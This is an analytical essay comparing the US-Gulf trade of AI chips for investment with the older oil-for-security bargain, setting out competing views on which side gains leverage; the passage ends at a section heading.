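# How trading computing power for Gulf capital differs from trading oil for security

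## The oil bargain and the compute bargain

The United States and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf have struck two large bargains. In the older one, usually called oil for security, Gulf producers kept oil flowing to the world market and the United States protected them from attack. In the newer one, which dates from 2025, the United States lets American AI chips into the Gulf in return for Gulf investment, building sites with plentiful energy, and a promise to keep Chinese AI at a distance. This bargain could fairly be called compute for capital, where compute means the processing power companies use to train and run AI systems.

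Many writers describe the compute bargain as a repeat of the oil bargain. "Compute is the new oil", says Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) likens control over computing infrastructure to control over oil as a source of power between states. Others see a change in the kind of relationship. Calabrese, in *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*, contrasts a transactional relationship of oil and arms with a deeper one built on technology. The direction of trade also differs, since the Gulf sells oil but buys chips.

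### Oil for security

Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) dates the Gulf's entry into the American-led order from 1933, when Standard Oil of California won a concession to look for oil in Saudi Arabia. Popular histories date it from February 1945, when President Franklin Roosevelt met King Abdulaziz aboard an American cruiser in the Suez Canal. The exchange of oil for protection was an informal practice that both sides kept up, and no treaty ever set it out. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours pumped the oil on which Western Europe and Japan rebuilt, and American companies shared the profits until the producers bought them out, as Saudi Arabia finished doing in 1980. The United States sent military trainers and warships, and took a larger role after Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf in 1971. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force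 against any outside power that tried to control the Gulf. The US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers during the Iran–Iraq war in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

Buyers everywhere paid for Gulf oil in dollars, and a good part of those dollars ended up in the United States, some of it in government debt. In July 1974 the US Treasury secretary, William Simon, travelled to Saudi Arabia to persuade the kingdom to put its new oil income into Treasury bonds. The Saudis bought them outside the ordinary auctions, and the Treasury kept the size of their holding secret until 2016, when it disclosed about $117 billion. Gulf states also spent oil money on American weapons. In 2010 alone the US government notified Congress of aircraft sales to Saudi Arabia worth up to $60 billion. Weapons made the buyer dependent on the United States in a way that bonds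 did not, because a fighter jet needs American spare parts and technicians for as long as it flies. In that respect the chip trade is more like the arms trade than the oil trade.

The only oil embargo that did serious harm began in October 1973. After the United States began resupplying Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria, Arab producers cut their output and banned shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. The official price of Gulf crude rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974. The ban itself had little effect because crude from one source can replace crude from another. Traders sent Arab oil to countries not covered by the ban and other oil to the United States. The harm came from the cut in total output, which affected friendly countries as well as the targets. Producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974. Importing countries then tried to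 limit the harm another embargo could do. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency, and in 1975 Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stockpile.

Shale reduced American dependence on imported oil more than any stockpile could. US crude output had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008. Drillers then combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks oil-bearing rock with high-pressure fluid, and by 2024 output had passed 13 million barrels a day. According to the US Energy Information Administration, imports from the Gulf fell from a peak of nearly 2.8 million barrels a day in 2001 to around half a million in 2024. Since 2020 the country has exported more petroleum than it has imported. A Gulf crisis still raises fuel prices for American drivers, because they pay the world price. But most Gulf crude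 now goes to Asia, so the United States protects a trade in which it is a minor customer.

### Compute for capital

An AI chip is a processor that performs many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to process images and later found well suited to AI. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the chips in the Gulf deals. The US Commerce Department decides which buyers abroad need an export licence, its permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. The chips run in data centres, and a campus is a group of data centres that share power and cooling on one site.

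The industry measures a campus by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because power limits how many chips can run. A plan that Nvidia and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, announced in October 2026 covers around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). If both figures describe the same machines, each chip uses about 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and a gigawatt would run some 320,000 of them. This is only a rough guide, because newer and older chips use different amounts of power.

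The bargain took shape during President Donald Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. On the day he landed in Riyadh, he rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, Joe Biden's detailed controls on chip exports. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) places the project under a new framework between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, builds the campus and operates it with American partners. Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to power it. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km, close enough for the campus to respond quickly to users there.

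The framework reserves the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. This makes the UAE as much a host for cloud companies as a buyer of computing power. The UAE also promised to stop the technology from reaching unauthorised users, and the two governments agreed to check customers' identities more strictly.

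Construction started with Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster in which G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. For its part, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the company's commitments are hard to separate from the state's.

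G42 had begun to break with China while Biden was still president. It sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms and took Huawei chips out of its data centres, and in April 2024 Microsoft signed a $1.5 billion deal in the UAE. But the break was incomplete. Phenomenal World notes that G42's stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, passed to another Abu Dhabi state vehicle, and that the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

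The best-known number in the bargain, 500,000 advanced chips a year, comes from unnamed people close to the talks. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the allowance would run up to 2027, in a deal still under negotiation. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* describes a preliminary agreement that might run to 2030, with a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Phenomenal World assigns all 500,000 to G42, which does not fit that draft. Three years at the ceiling would bring in 1.5 million chips, which at Humain's ratio would need about 4.7 GW, nearly the whole campus. The ceiling is a poor guide to actual deliveries, however. The Commerce Department's November 2025 approval for G42 covered up to 35,000 chips, although Washington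 eased the rules for the UAE in July 2026.

Money flows in the other direction. In March 2025, two months before the campus announcement, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Calabrese mentions that this includes a $25 billion commitment to data centres and clean energy, less than 2 per cent of the total. Spread evenly, the pledge would come to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output, so it is better read as a statement of intent than as a payment schedule. Some Gulf investment in American AI predates the 2025 deals. MGX, an investment firm that G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024, was a main backer of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October. Investment picked up after Trump's visit. Qatar's sovereign fund joined a $13 billion round for Anthropic and then, with MGX, a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's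 xAI.

Saudi Arabia's part of the bargain runs through Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. The Saudis have pledged up to $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Humain's targets, as Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, reports them, are 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. It means to get there through a series of partnerships:

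- NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Humain would build up to 500 MW over five years, with several hundred thousand of its chips. That November the two companies raised the number to as many as 600,000 over three years and divided them between Saudi Arabia and the United States.
- xAI and Humain plan a 500 MW data centre in the kingdom, also with Nvidia chips.
- AMD and Cisco have a joint venture with Humain for up to 1 GW by 2030.

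These plans may overlap, so adding them together could count the same capacity twice.

### What is running in December 2026

Very little of this capacity is in service. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW at the Abu Dhabi campus. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the facility is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before regular work begins. Those 200 MW are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the full plan. Crews are mobilising for the next phase. G42's data centre company, Khazna, is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

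The remaining 4 GW may never be built on one site. Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that, after Iranian attacks on the UAE, officials would probably spread the later phases across the country, though G42 maintained that work was going as planned. Electricity is another constraint, since the complete project could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

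Humain already has chips running, but on a small scale and later than it planned. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). On 31 August 2026 AMD (2026) announced that a cluster of its chips was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, but did not give the cluster's size. The next phase, of up to 250 MW, should start coming online in the second half of 2027.

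Humain's Nvidia cloud is running too, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among its first customers. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* puts its planned capacity at roughly 35 MW by mid-2027, so it is presumably smaller today. Humain says customers already use more than 90 per cent of the cluster, which is a sign of demand, though a small cluster is much easier to fill than a gigawatt-scale one.

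The larger Saudi sites are at an earlier stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that building had begun on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. In October Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, a job worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

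Both countries already have data centres. Saudi Arabia's, most of them unconnected with Humain, had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. The UAE has about 500 MW, based on around 50 watts per person and a population of just over 10 million. The Abu Dhabi plan would multiply the UAE's total about tenfold, and Humain's 2030 target is four times the Saudi total in early 2026.

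### Leverage, and how to compare the two trades

Leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening to withhold something it would be harmed by losing. The harm depends on the party's outside option, meaning what it could turn to if the bargain ended. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that the power to interrupt trade gives a country influence over any partner that would struggle to replace that trade. He had in mind Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), arguing that power comes from asymmetric interdependence, where both sides would lose from a break but one would lose more.

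Suppose a bakery makes £1,000 a week and buys all its flour from one mill, which earns £100 a week from the sales. If they stopped trading, the baker would lose ten times as much as the miller. So if the miller asks her to stop buying eggs from a farmer he dislikes, she will probably agree. Then a second mill opens further away, with flour that would cost her £50 a week more. Ending the trade with the first mill would now cost her £50 a week and the miller £100. She can therefore buy eggs from anyone, even though she still buys the same flour from the same mill.

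The harm from a break also depends on how long it takes to adjust. If the new mill needs a month to start deliveries, a sudden break still costs the bakery £1,000 a week until they arrive. Keohane and Nye used "sensitivity" for the harm a party suffers before it has adjusted and "vulnerability" for the harm that remains afterwards. In 1973 the United States was highly sensitive to a cut in oil supplies. The stockpile reduced that sensitivity, and shale later reduced American vulnerability, even though Gulf producers kept selling much the same product.

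The comparison below sets out the physical and commercial differences between the two goods.

| | Oil | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies them? | Gulf states, in competition with other producers, including the United States | Nvidia and AMD, which design them in the United States and have most of them made in Taiwan; US export rules govern sales |
| Does use consume them? | Yes. A barrel burns once, and the buyer needs another | No. An installed chip goes on working after deliveries stop, until it fails or its owner retires it |
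| How fast do they lose value? | Crude keeps in storage; its price follows the market and not its age | Within a few years, as faster and more efficient chips come out |
| Can the supplier control them after delivery? | No | In part. Licence conditions, repairs and software updates continue after delivery; tracking and remote shutdown are under debate |
| Who pays whom? | Oil buyers pay Gulf producers, who spend part of the money on US arms and Treasury bonds | Gulf companies and US cloud firms pay the chip makers; Gulf funds invest in the United States; customers pay to use the Gulf data centres |

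## Three views of who gains the leverage

Writers who know how chips differ from oil still disagree about which side can put pressure on the other. Some expect compute to tie the United States to the Gulf as oil once did. Others think leverage has shifted from the Gulf to the United States, because the Gulf now buys something it cannot make and needs American permission to get. Still others think Washington has more leverage before the chips ship than it will once American companies rely on Gulf sites.

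### Compute will bind Washington to the Gulf

Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make the case for a second oil-like tie in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. They wrote it early in 2026, when war with Iran looked likely but had not begun. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI developers need more and more computing, and computing needs electricity. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and that share could triple by 2028.
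2. Slow permits and crowded grids make it hard to build enough data centres in the United States, which pushes companies to build abroad.
3. Saudi Arabia and the UAE offer cheap energy, plenty of capital and light regulation. American companies can also reach users in Africa and Asia from there.
4. Data centres and undersea cables are exposed to attack in a region where Iran and its allies have hit oil facilities before.

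If all this is right, the United States will rely on the Gulf to expand its AI industry and will have to help keep the region safe. They conclude that compute will "bind Washington to the Gulf much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges". They are referring to the 2025 National Security Strategy, which gives the Middle East a lower priority, partly because the United States now exports more oil than it imports.

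In this argument, Gulf governments can gain leverage without threatening anyone. For most of the oil era, the United States protected the Gulf because any stoppage in oil supplies would have hurt Americans, whether an embargo or an Iraqi invasion caused it. Data centres full of American companies' equipment could give the United States a similar reason to stay in the region.

Yacoubian and Zabin concede one large difference between compute and oil, which is that compute has no "single geographic capture point". Whoever controls an oilfield controls the oil, but a data centre still needs chips, software and energy, often from other countries. They therefore doubt that anyone could use compute for an embargo like the one in 1973, and expect pressure at the separate chokepoints to be more limited.

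They describe a fairly even exchange, in which each side supplies what the other lacks, although they call it asymmetric interdependence. They also think the Gulf has a reasonable outside option in China, which they regard as "a viable alternative" for AI platforms and infrastructure. Most analysts who think leverage has reversed would dispute that.

Daniel Benaim, who oversaw Arabian Peninsula policy at the State Department under Biden, writes in his December 2025 essay *Compute Is the New Oil* that computing power already stands "alongside crude oil as a pillar of the U.S.-Gulf relationship". He thinks the Gulf could overtake Europe and India to become the world's third-largest hub for AI computing.

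His title, though, suggests a closer parallel with oil than his argument does. In the full essay, reprinted in Vandenbroeck's *America and the Gulf Must Work Together on Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the United States has the leverage to enforce its terms because AI chips need replacing every few years. If Saudi Arabia or the UAE broke the terms, Washington could hold back the next shipment, though he would keep that as a last resort. He adds that the more electricity the United States can generate for AI, the more of the world's demand it can serve from its own territory. So compute can be a pillar of the relationship even if one side holds most of the leverage.

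In his December 2025 study for the Middle East Institute, Soliman argues that the United States and the Gulf should sign a formal compact because the United States needs Gulf energy and capital, while the Gulf needs American chips and talent. The Gulf has the energy. Its six monarchies generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, running at full power all year, would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or 6 per cent of that.

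He estimates that the Gulf could take 5 to 10 per cent of the new AI chips that companies install worldwide over the next decade. A loss on that scale can matter, as it did when the Arab production cuts of late 1973 removed about 7 per cent of the world's oil output. But his estimate covers only new chips, not all the computing in use, and many of the Gulf's chips would serve customers in Asia and Africa. Losing them would cost American cloud companies revenue but would not necessarily stop AI work in the United States.

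Soliman also wants Washington to expand its power supply at home, since relying only on foreign partners would bring "unacceptable strategic risk". He told the BBC that the 2025 deals "are more about China than about the Gulf". On that reading, the United States needs the Gulf partly as a customer, to keep it from buying Chinese systems, and would still need it even if American data centres had enough electricity.

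Gulf rulers hope for this sort of American dependence, according to Ilan Zalayat of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. His January 2026 paper, *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, traces the plan to September 2019, when an attack on Saudi oil facilities halted nearly half of the kingdom's production and the United States did not strike back. The rulers concluded that their oil no longer mattered enough to guarantee American protection. They are now building data centres with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other American companies, reasoning that Washington will defend these sites if the world economy cannot do without them. They also hope that their pledges to invest more than $3 trillion in the United States will keep future presidents friendly.

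Zalayat reports this as the rulers' reasoning and does not predict that it will work. He points to their "decisive dependence" on imported hardware. The 2019 attack cut Saudi oil output by half without bringing American retaliation, so for the reasoning to hold, data centres would have to matter more to the United States than that oil did. Unlike the Saudi oil facilities, much of the equipment in the data centres belongs to American companies, so a missile that hits an Amazon data centre damages American property.

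The 2026 war, in which Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, has put pressure on what RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the Gulf's "strategy of indispensability". But in July, months into the war, Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) still presented the Gulf states as partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, and their value to Washington as no longer resting only on oil, shipping lanes and military bases.

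### The leverage has already reversed

In 1973 the United States was a buyer facing a sellers' embargo. In the chip trade the Gulf states are the buyers, and several analysts think this gives Washington the sort of power that oil producers once had.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published after Trump's 2025 Gulf tour, gives the simplest version of the argument for American leverage. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have ambitious AI plans but cannot make advanced chips. Only the United States can supply them in large numbers, because export controls deny Chinese manufacturers the best chipmaking tools. American companies need their government's permission to ship the chips. Washington can therefore demand something in return for its permission, on top of what the buyer pays Nvidia.

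Lawfare also suggests that, in return, the Gulf states could agree to limit their investments in Chinese AI, replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, and help pay for American data centres in poorer countries. Saudi Aramco's venture arm, for example, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese start-up Zhipu in 2024. A full break with China looks unrealistic because existing systems mix Chinese and American technology. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relies on Tencent's cloud, according to Lawfare, while Yacoubian and Zabin describe it as a joint project of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI.

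The best evidence for this view is G42's break with Huawei, because the company gave up a supplier it was already using to get American chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 analysis of the region's AI strategies, concludes that the UAE's deal with Microsoft made American permission "a precondition for building ostensibly sovereign infrastructure". Some regional media see it similarly. Middle East Online's *Pax Silica* argues that energy dependence once meant relying on imported oil, and that digital dependence now means relying on other countries' AI systems, cloud services and chips.

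Kody McKinley, a US Army special operations veteran, argues that Washington keeps its leverage after the chips are delivered. In War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), he compares American-backed data centres to military bases, since both give Washington a lasting presence in a partner country. Microsoft's investment in G42 came with an American board member, deeper audits and a requirement to run on Microsoft's cloud software. When the US government approved chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, it restricted access by staff from embargoed countries. McKinley thinks such arrangements give Washington "real veto power", because each form of access can be audited or withdrawn. He also calls the leverage fragile, because rules that look strict on paper may fail in practice and a successful attack on a data centre would damage the partner's trust.

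American officials have made a related case for the deals. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, promising that the great majority of the computing in the UAE would be "owned & operated by American cloud companies". Sacks also pointed to a provision under which the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large as its own. American ownership gives Washington leverage that does not depend on export rules. Under the CLOUD Act, for instance, American courts can order a US company to hand over data it stores abroad.

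But ownership also supports the opposite conclusion, because the more of the equipment American companies own, the more they lose if a Gulf government closes a site or an Iranian missile hits it. Sacks's promise therefore fits Yacoubian and Zabin's argument just as well as McKinley's.

When Gulf states sold oil, they could coordinate through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which set production targets for its members. In AI, the UAE and Saudi Arabia compete with each other. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, they lose bargaining power by building separate data centres and negotiating separately for chips. Buying jointly would not make the chips easier to replace, but it would stop Washington from offering one country better terms to put pressure on the other.

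Using this kind of leverage can weaken it. McKinley writes that the Biden administration's export rules and its plans for checks on cloud customers slowed American deals in the Gulf. Huawei had a cloud region in Riyadh that could serve Saudi customers immediately, and buyers used it to bargain for better terms from American companies. He found no documented wave of customers switching to Huawei, so the effect was modest, but it ran against Washington's aims.

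A government may also have leverage and not use it. American officials have pressed Saudi Arabia about Huawei's role in its 5G network since 2019. Huawei is still in the network, and in November 2025 the kingdom got its American chips anyway, subject to security and reporting requirements. This may be because the Saudi relationship is too important for Washington to risk over telecoms equipment.

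Washington has since given up much of its control over the UAE's access to chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that a July 2026 rule easing chip exports to the UAE "handed away" control over compute for little visible return. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported a possible motive, the UAE's growing importance to American strategy towards Iran. If so, the UAE won the concession through a traditional security partnership while its AI campus was still unfinished.

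### Washington is strong now and weaker later

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, both then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accept the main points of both arguments but think they apply at different times. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) opens with Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million. Prospectors struck oil there in 1902, and oil production has since earned the state more than $180 billion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that Washington could be in Russia's position, selling a strategic asset before it knows what the asset is worth.

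They argue that the United States had the stronger position in 2025 because chips were scarce and China could not make enough even for its own companies, so the Gulf had no comparable offer elsewhere. They argue that this position would later weaken because Gulf power and capital are cheap. Once a few AI developers use them, competitors will feel they have to follow, even if Washington allows sales only to American companies. The most advanced AI systems would then run on the territory of governments with their own interests and close ties to China. The result could be "another dependency that could last just as long and be just as destructive" as the dependence on Gulf oil.

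This seems hard to reconcile with their claim that worries about American electricity are overblown because regulators could speed up permits and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have energy to spare. If so many alternatives exist, it is unclear why the United States would become dependent on the Gulf.

The UAE gains leverage over a cloud company once a data centre is running, because the company would need years to move, even if its alternatives are as good as before. Suppose an American company can build in Abu Dhabi or in Norway, and Norway would cost it $200 million a year more. Before the company builds, the UAE cannot demand favours worth more than $200 million a year, because the company would choose Norway. Now suppose the Abu Dhabi site is running and earns $5 billion a year. If the UAE shut it down, the company would lose that income until it had a replacement. Just Security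 estimates that connecting even a 100 MW data centre in the United States takes about two years, so the loss could reach $10 billion.

In Keohane and Nye's terms, the company's vulnerability is low and its sensitivity is high. Raymond Vernon called a similar shift among foreign investors in mines and oilfields the "obsolescing bargain". The UAE would also be harmed, since it would lose the site's business and frighten off other investors, so it would probably save such a threat for something it cared about a great deal.

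How many chips would it take for the balance to shift? In a second article a week later, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, are any good, suggested some thresholds. They counted in H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power:

- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk.
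- More than about 400,000 H100s' worth over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres big enough for the most advanced AI.
- More than a million by 2027, all for one company, could be enough for the largest AI training cluster in the world.

They count one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. On that basis, the 100,000 chips a year that the 2025 draft deal set aside for G42 would equal 500,000 H100s in two years, above the middle threshold. The 35,000 chips the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would equal fewer than 90,000. By this measure, the bargain had barely begun to shift the balance by the end of 2025.

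These thresholds mostly measure how close Gulf companies are to competing with American ones, though. They measure less well how much American companies depend on Gulf sites. The two dangers need different remedies. Giving most of the chips to American operators, as the draft deal did, makes it harder for G42 to build a rival to the leading American models, but it also moves more of the American industry to the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would therefore limit both dangers by keeping American companies' largest operations in the United States and holding Emirati companies a generation behind.

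They also want Washington to get its concessions early, while its leverage is "likely the greatest the country will have for years to come". They suggest that, besides seeking curbs on Gulf investment in Chinese AI, Washington could ask the UAE and Saudi Arabia to end joint military exercises with China or support American positions at the United Nations. They would give little weight to investment promises, which often include projects already under way.

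Like Benaim, they would respond to broken promises by refusing new licences. They estimate that chips last three to five years, so the threat should keep a buyer to its promises. American leverage would therefore fall after a large shipment and recover as the chips aged, unless by then the Gulf could buy good replacements from China. Soliman, who is far keener on the deals, also thinks China may close the gap in a few years, and he wants Washington to draw the Gulf into American systems before it does.

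### Why Gulf governments build anyway

Gulf commentators can be blunter than Americans about the Gulf's dependence. "They hold all the chips," the analyst Obaid AlZaabi says of the United States in i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). By AlZaabi's account, the UAE was close to both Washington and Beijing until the Americans insisted that their AI partners work with nobody else. The UAE then had to choose a side, and it chose the American one. AlZaabi argues that staying outside both systems would have been worse.

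In return, AlZaabi says, the UAE wants to supply computing to customers from the Balkans and East Africa to Central Asia and the Indian subcontinent. Soliman describes a similar calculation among Gulf governments, which believe that cheap oil and competitively priced computing together would give them new economic influence. A company in Nairobi or Karachi that ran its business on Emirati computing would find it hard to switch suppliers. The UAE could therefore consider it a good trade to gain leverage over its neighbours even if its position with Washington weakened.

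An Emirati writer makes the same bet in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*. The writer, whose grandfather dived for pearls and whose father worked in oil, hopes compute will be the next source of wealth. The family history is a warning, because the Gulf's pearl trade collapsed around 1930, when Japanese growers learned to culture pearls cheaply and the Depression cut demand. The writer wants the UAE to produce compute and rent it to the whole region, and calls this the country's most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail.

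The outlook for oil makes the risk easier to accept. Gulf producers can pump a barrel for less than $10, compared with more than $50 for American shale, according to Alzabin in *PetroCompute*, so they may well outlast their competitors. But a growing share of a shrinking market would leave their budgets more exposed to the oil price and weaken their influence as guardians of the world's energy supply. Zalayat adds a domestic reason. Gulf governments levy little tax and use energy income to pay for generous welfare and public jobs, and in return their citizens accept having no say in politics. The rulers need another source of income to maintain that arrangement when oil can no longer pay for it.

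Refusing American chips would not make the Gulf states independent either. ORF Middle East's *Technology Sovereignty After Conflict* points out that only the United States and China come close to having every part of an AI industry, and that most other states can only "manage dependencies". A country without its own data centres has to rent computing from abroad, often from the same American companies, and has no site or electricity to bargain with.

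Gulf governments manage their dependence by spreading it across companies from several countries. MGX has invested in the French AI company Mistral. An Abu Dhabi university built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen, an open-source model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with help from the American chip maker Cerebras. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds that such moves give Gulf states more options without making them independent.

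Officials in Abu Dhabi told visiting researchers much the same. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that they accept the national security case for American export controls and say they are "decoupling" from China in AI, while trying to keep wider economic ties with both countries. The Emirati embassy in Washington helped arrange some of the meetings, so this is presumably the message the government wanted Americans to hear.

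### Different dates and different actors

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims concern different times. Lawfare describes a bargain that was still under negotiation, when the Gulf had few advanced chips and American companies had little to lose there. Yacoubian and Zabin describe what would happen "should compute become as strategically significant as oil". Both claims can be right, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy in effect accept both.

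"The United States" and "the Gulf" also stand for several parties each, and these depend on one another for different things:

| Who depends | On whom | For what | When the dependence is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, Humain and other Gulf buyers | Nvidia, AMD and the US government | Chips, parts and permission to import them | Before delivery, and again when chips need replacing |
| American cloud companies and AI developers | Gulf governments | Sites and electricity | Once large campuses are in regular use |
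| American AI companies | Gulf state funds | Investment | When they raise money and other investors hold back |
| Gulf governments | The US military | Protection | When Iran threatens or attacks |
| Customers in Africa and Asia | Data centres in the Gulf | Computing | Once their businesses run on it |

A dependence in one row can create pressure in another. Suppose Microsoft ran a large part of its AI services from Abu Dhabi. If the US government then wanted to punish the UAE by withholding chips, Microsoft would have good reason to lobby against it, even if the UAE made no threat or request. Such lobbying by American companies is probably the most realistic way for a Gulf campus to give its host influence in Washington.

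The parties may also change sides. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, according to Just Security. That would give Washington more oversight of G42 but also put more American property on Emirati soil. The US government also does not control everything American companies do. In November 2026, without any official in Washington withholding a licence, a scandal at Nvidia brought what Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) called "new uncertainty" to the Middle East's technology plans.

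On 15 November 2026 the UAE, Qatar, Israel and other partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement to protect AI supply chains and critical infrastructure. The declaration is consistent with the view that compute will bind Washington, because the United States now treats Gulf states as partners in protecting infrastructure. It is also consistent with the view that leverage has reversed, since the Gulf states joined on American terms.

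### The questions on which they part

Some of the disagreement is real, and no amount of care with dates and actors removes it. It comes down to six questions of fact:

- Who can stop the supply? Analysts who think leverage has reversed assume that Washington can refuse chips to a Gulf buyer and would be willing to. Oil producers could cut off supply only by working together, and hurt themselves in doing so. The US government can act alone, but its July 2026 rule lets approved entities in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence.
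- How fast does a campus decay without new chips, parts and software? Benaim, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy all rely on frequent replacement. If old chips stay useful for much longer than three to five years, a Gulf owner could wait out an American refusal.
- Can anyone outside a data centre track its chips or switch them off? McKinley wants exports to come with location tracking and monitoring of what the chips do. If this worked, Washington would keep its hold between deliveries. If owners could defeat it, the US government would have to rely on the next shipment.
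- How far will the United States come to rely on Gulf sites? Yacoubian and Zabin call Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think companies can find the energy elsewhere. The answer depends on how much American AI work actually moves to the Gulf and how quickly it could move out again.
- Who protects the sites, and at what price? The Gulf rulers in Zalayat's account expect valuable data centres to bring American protection. They could instead give Iran more targets and leave Gulf governments needing American air defences more than before.
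- What could each side use instead? Yacoubian and Zabin see China as a workable alternative for the Gulf, while Lawfare doubts that China can supply enough good chips. On the American side, the question is whether AI companies could replace Gulf money and electricity at a price they could bear.

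## Who can stop the supply

An oil producer that wants to punish one country has to raise the price for all of them. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $80 a barrel, and that losing 1 per cent of the supply raises the price by about 10 per cent, because drivers and factories cannot quickly use less. If a country that pumps 10 million barrels a day halves its output, the price rises to $120 for every buyer. Its income falls from $800 million a day to $600 million, while its competitors sell as much as before at the higher price. But if a group of countries that together pump 30 million barrels a day shares the same cut of 5 million barrels, the group's income rises from $2.4 billion a day to $3 billion. So producers need one another for an embargo to work, and an embargo can make them richer, as it did in 1973 and 1974.

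A refused export licence has a much narrower effect. If the US Commerce Department turns down G42, only G42 goes without the chips. While chips are scarce, other buyers may get theirs sooner. The US government can refuse a licence without partners, but it earns nothing by doing so, and Nvidia loses the sale unless another customer takes the chips.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

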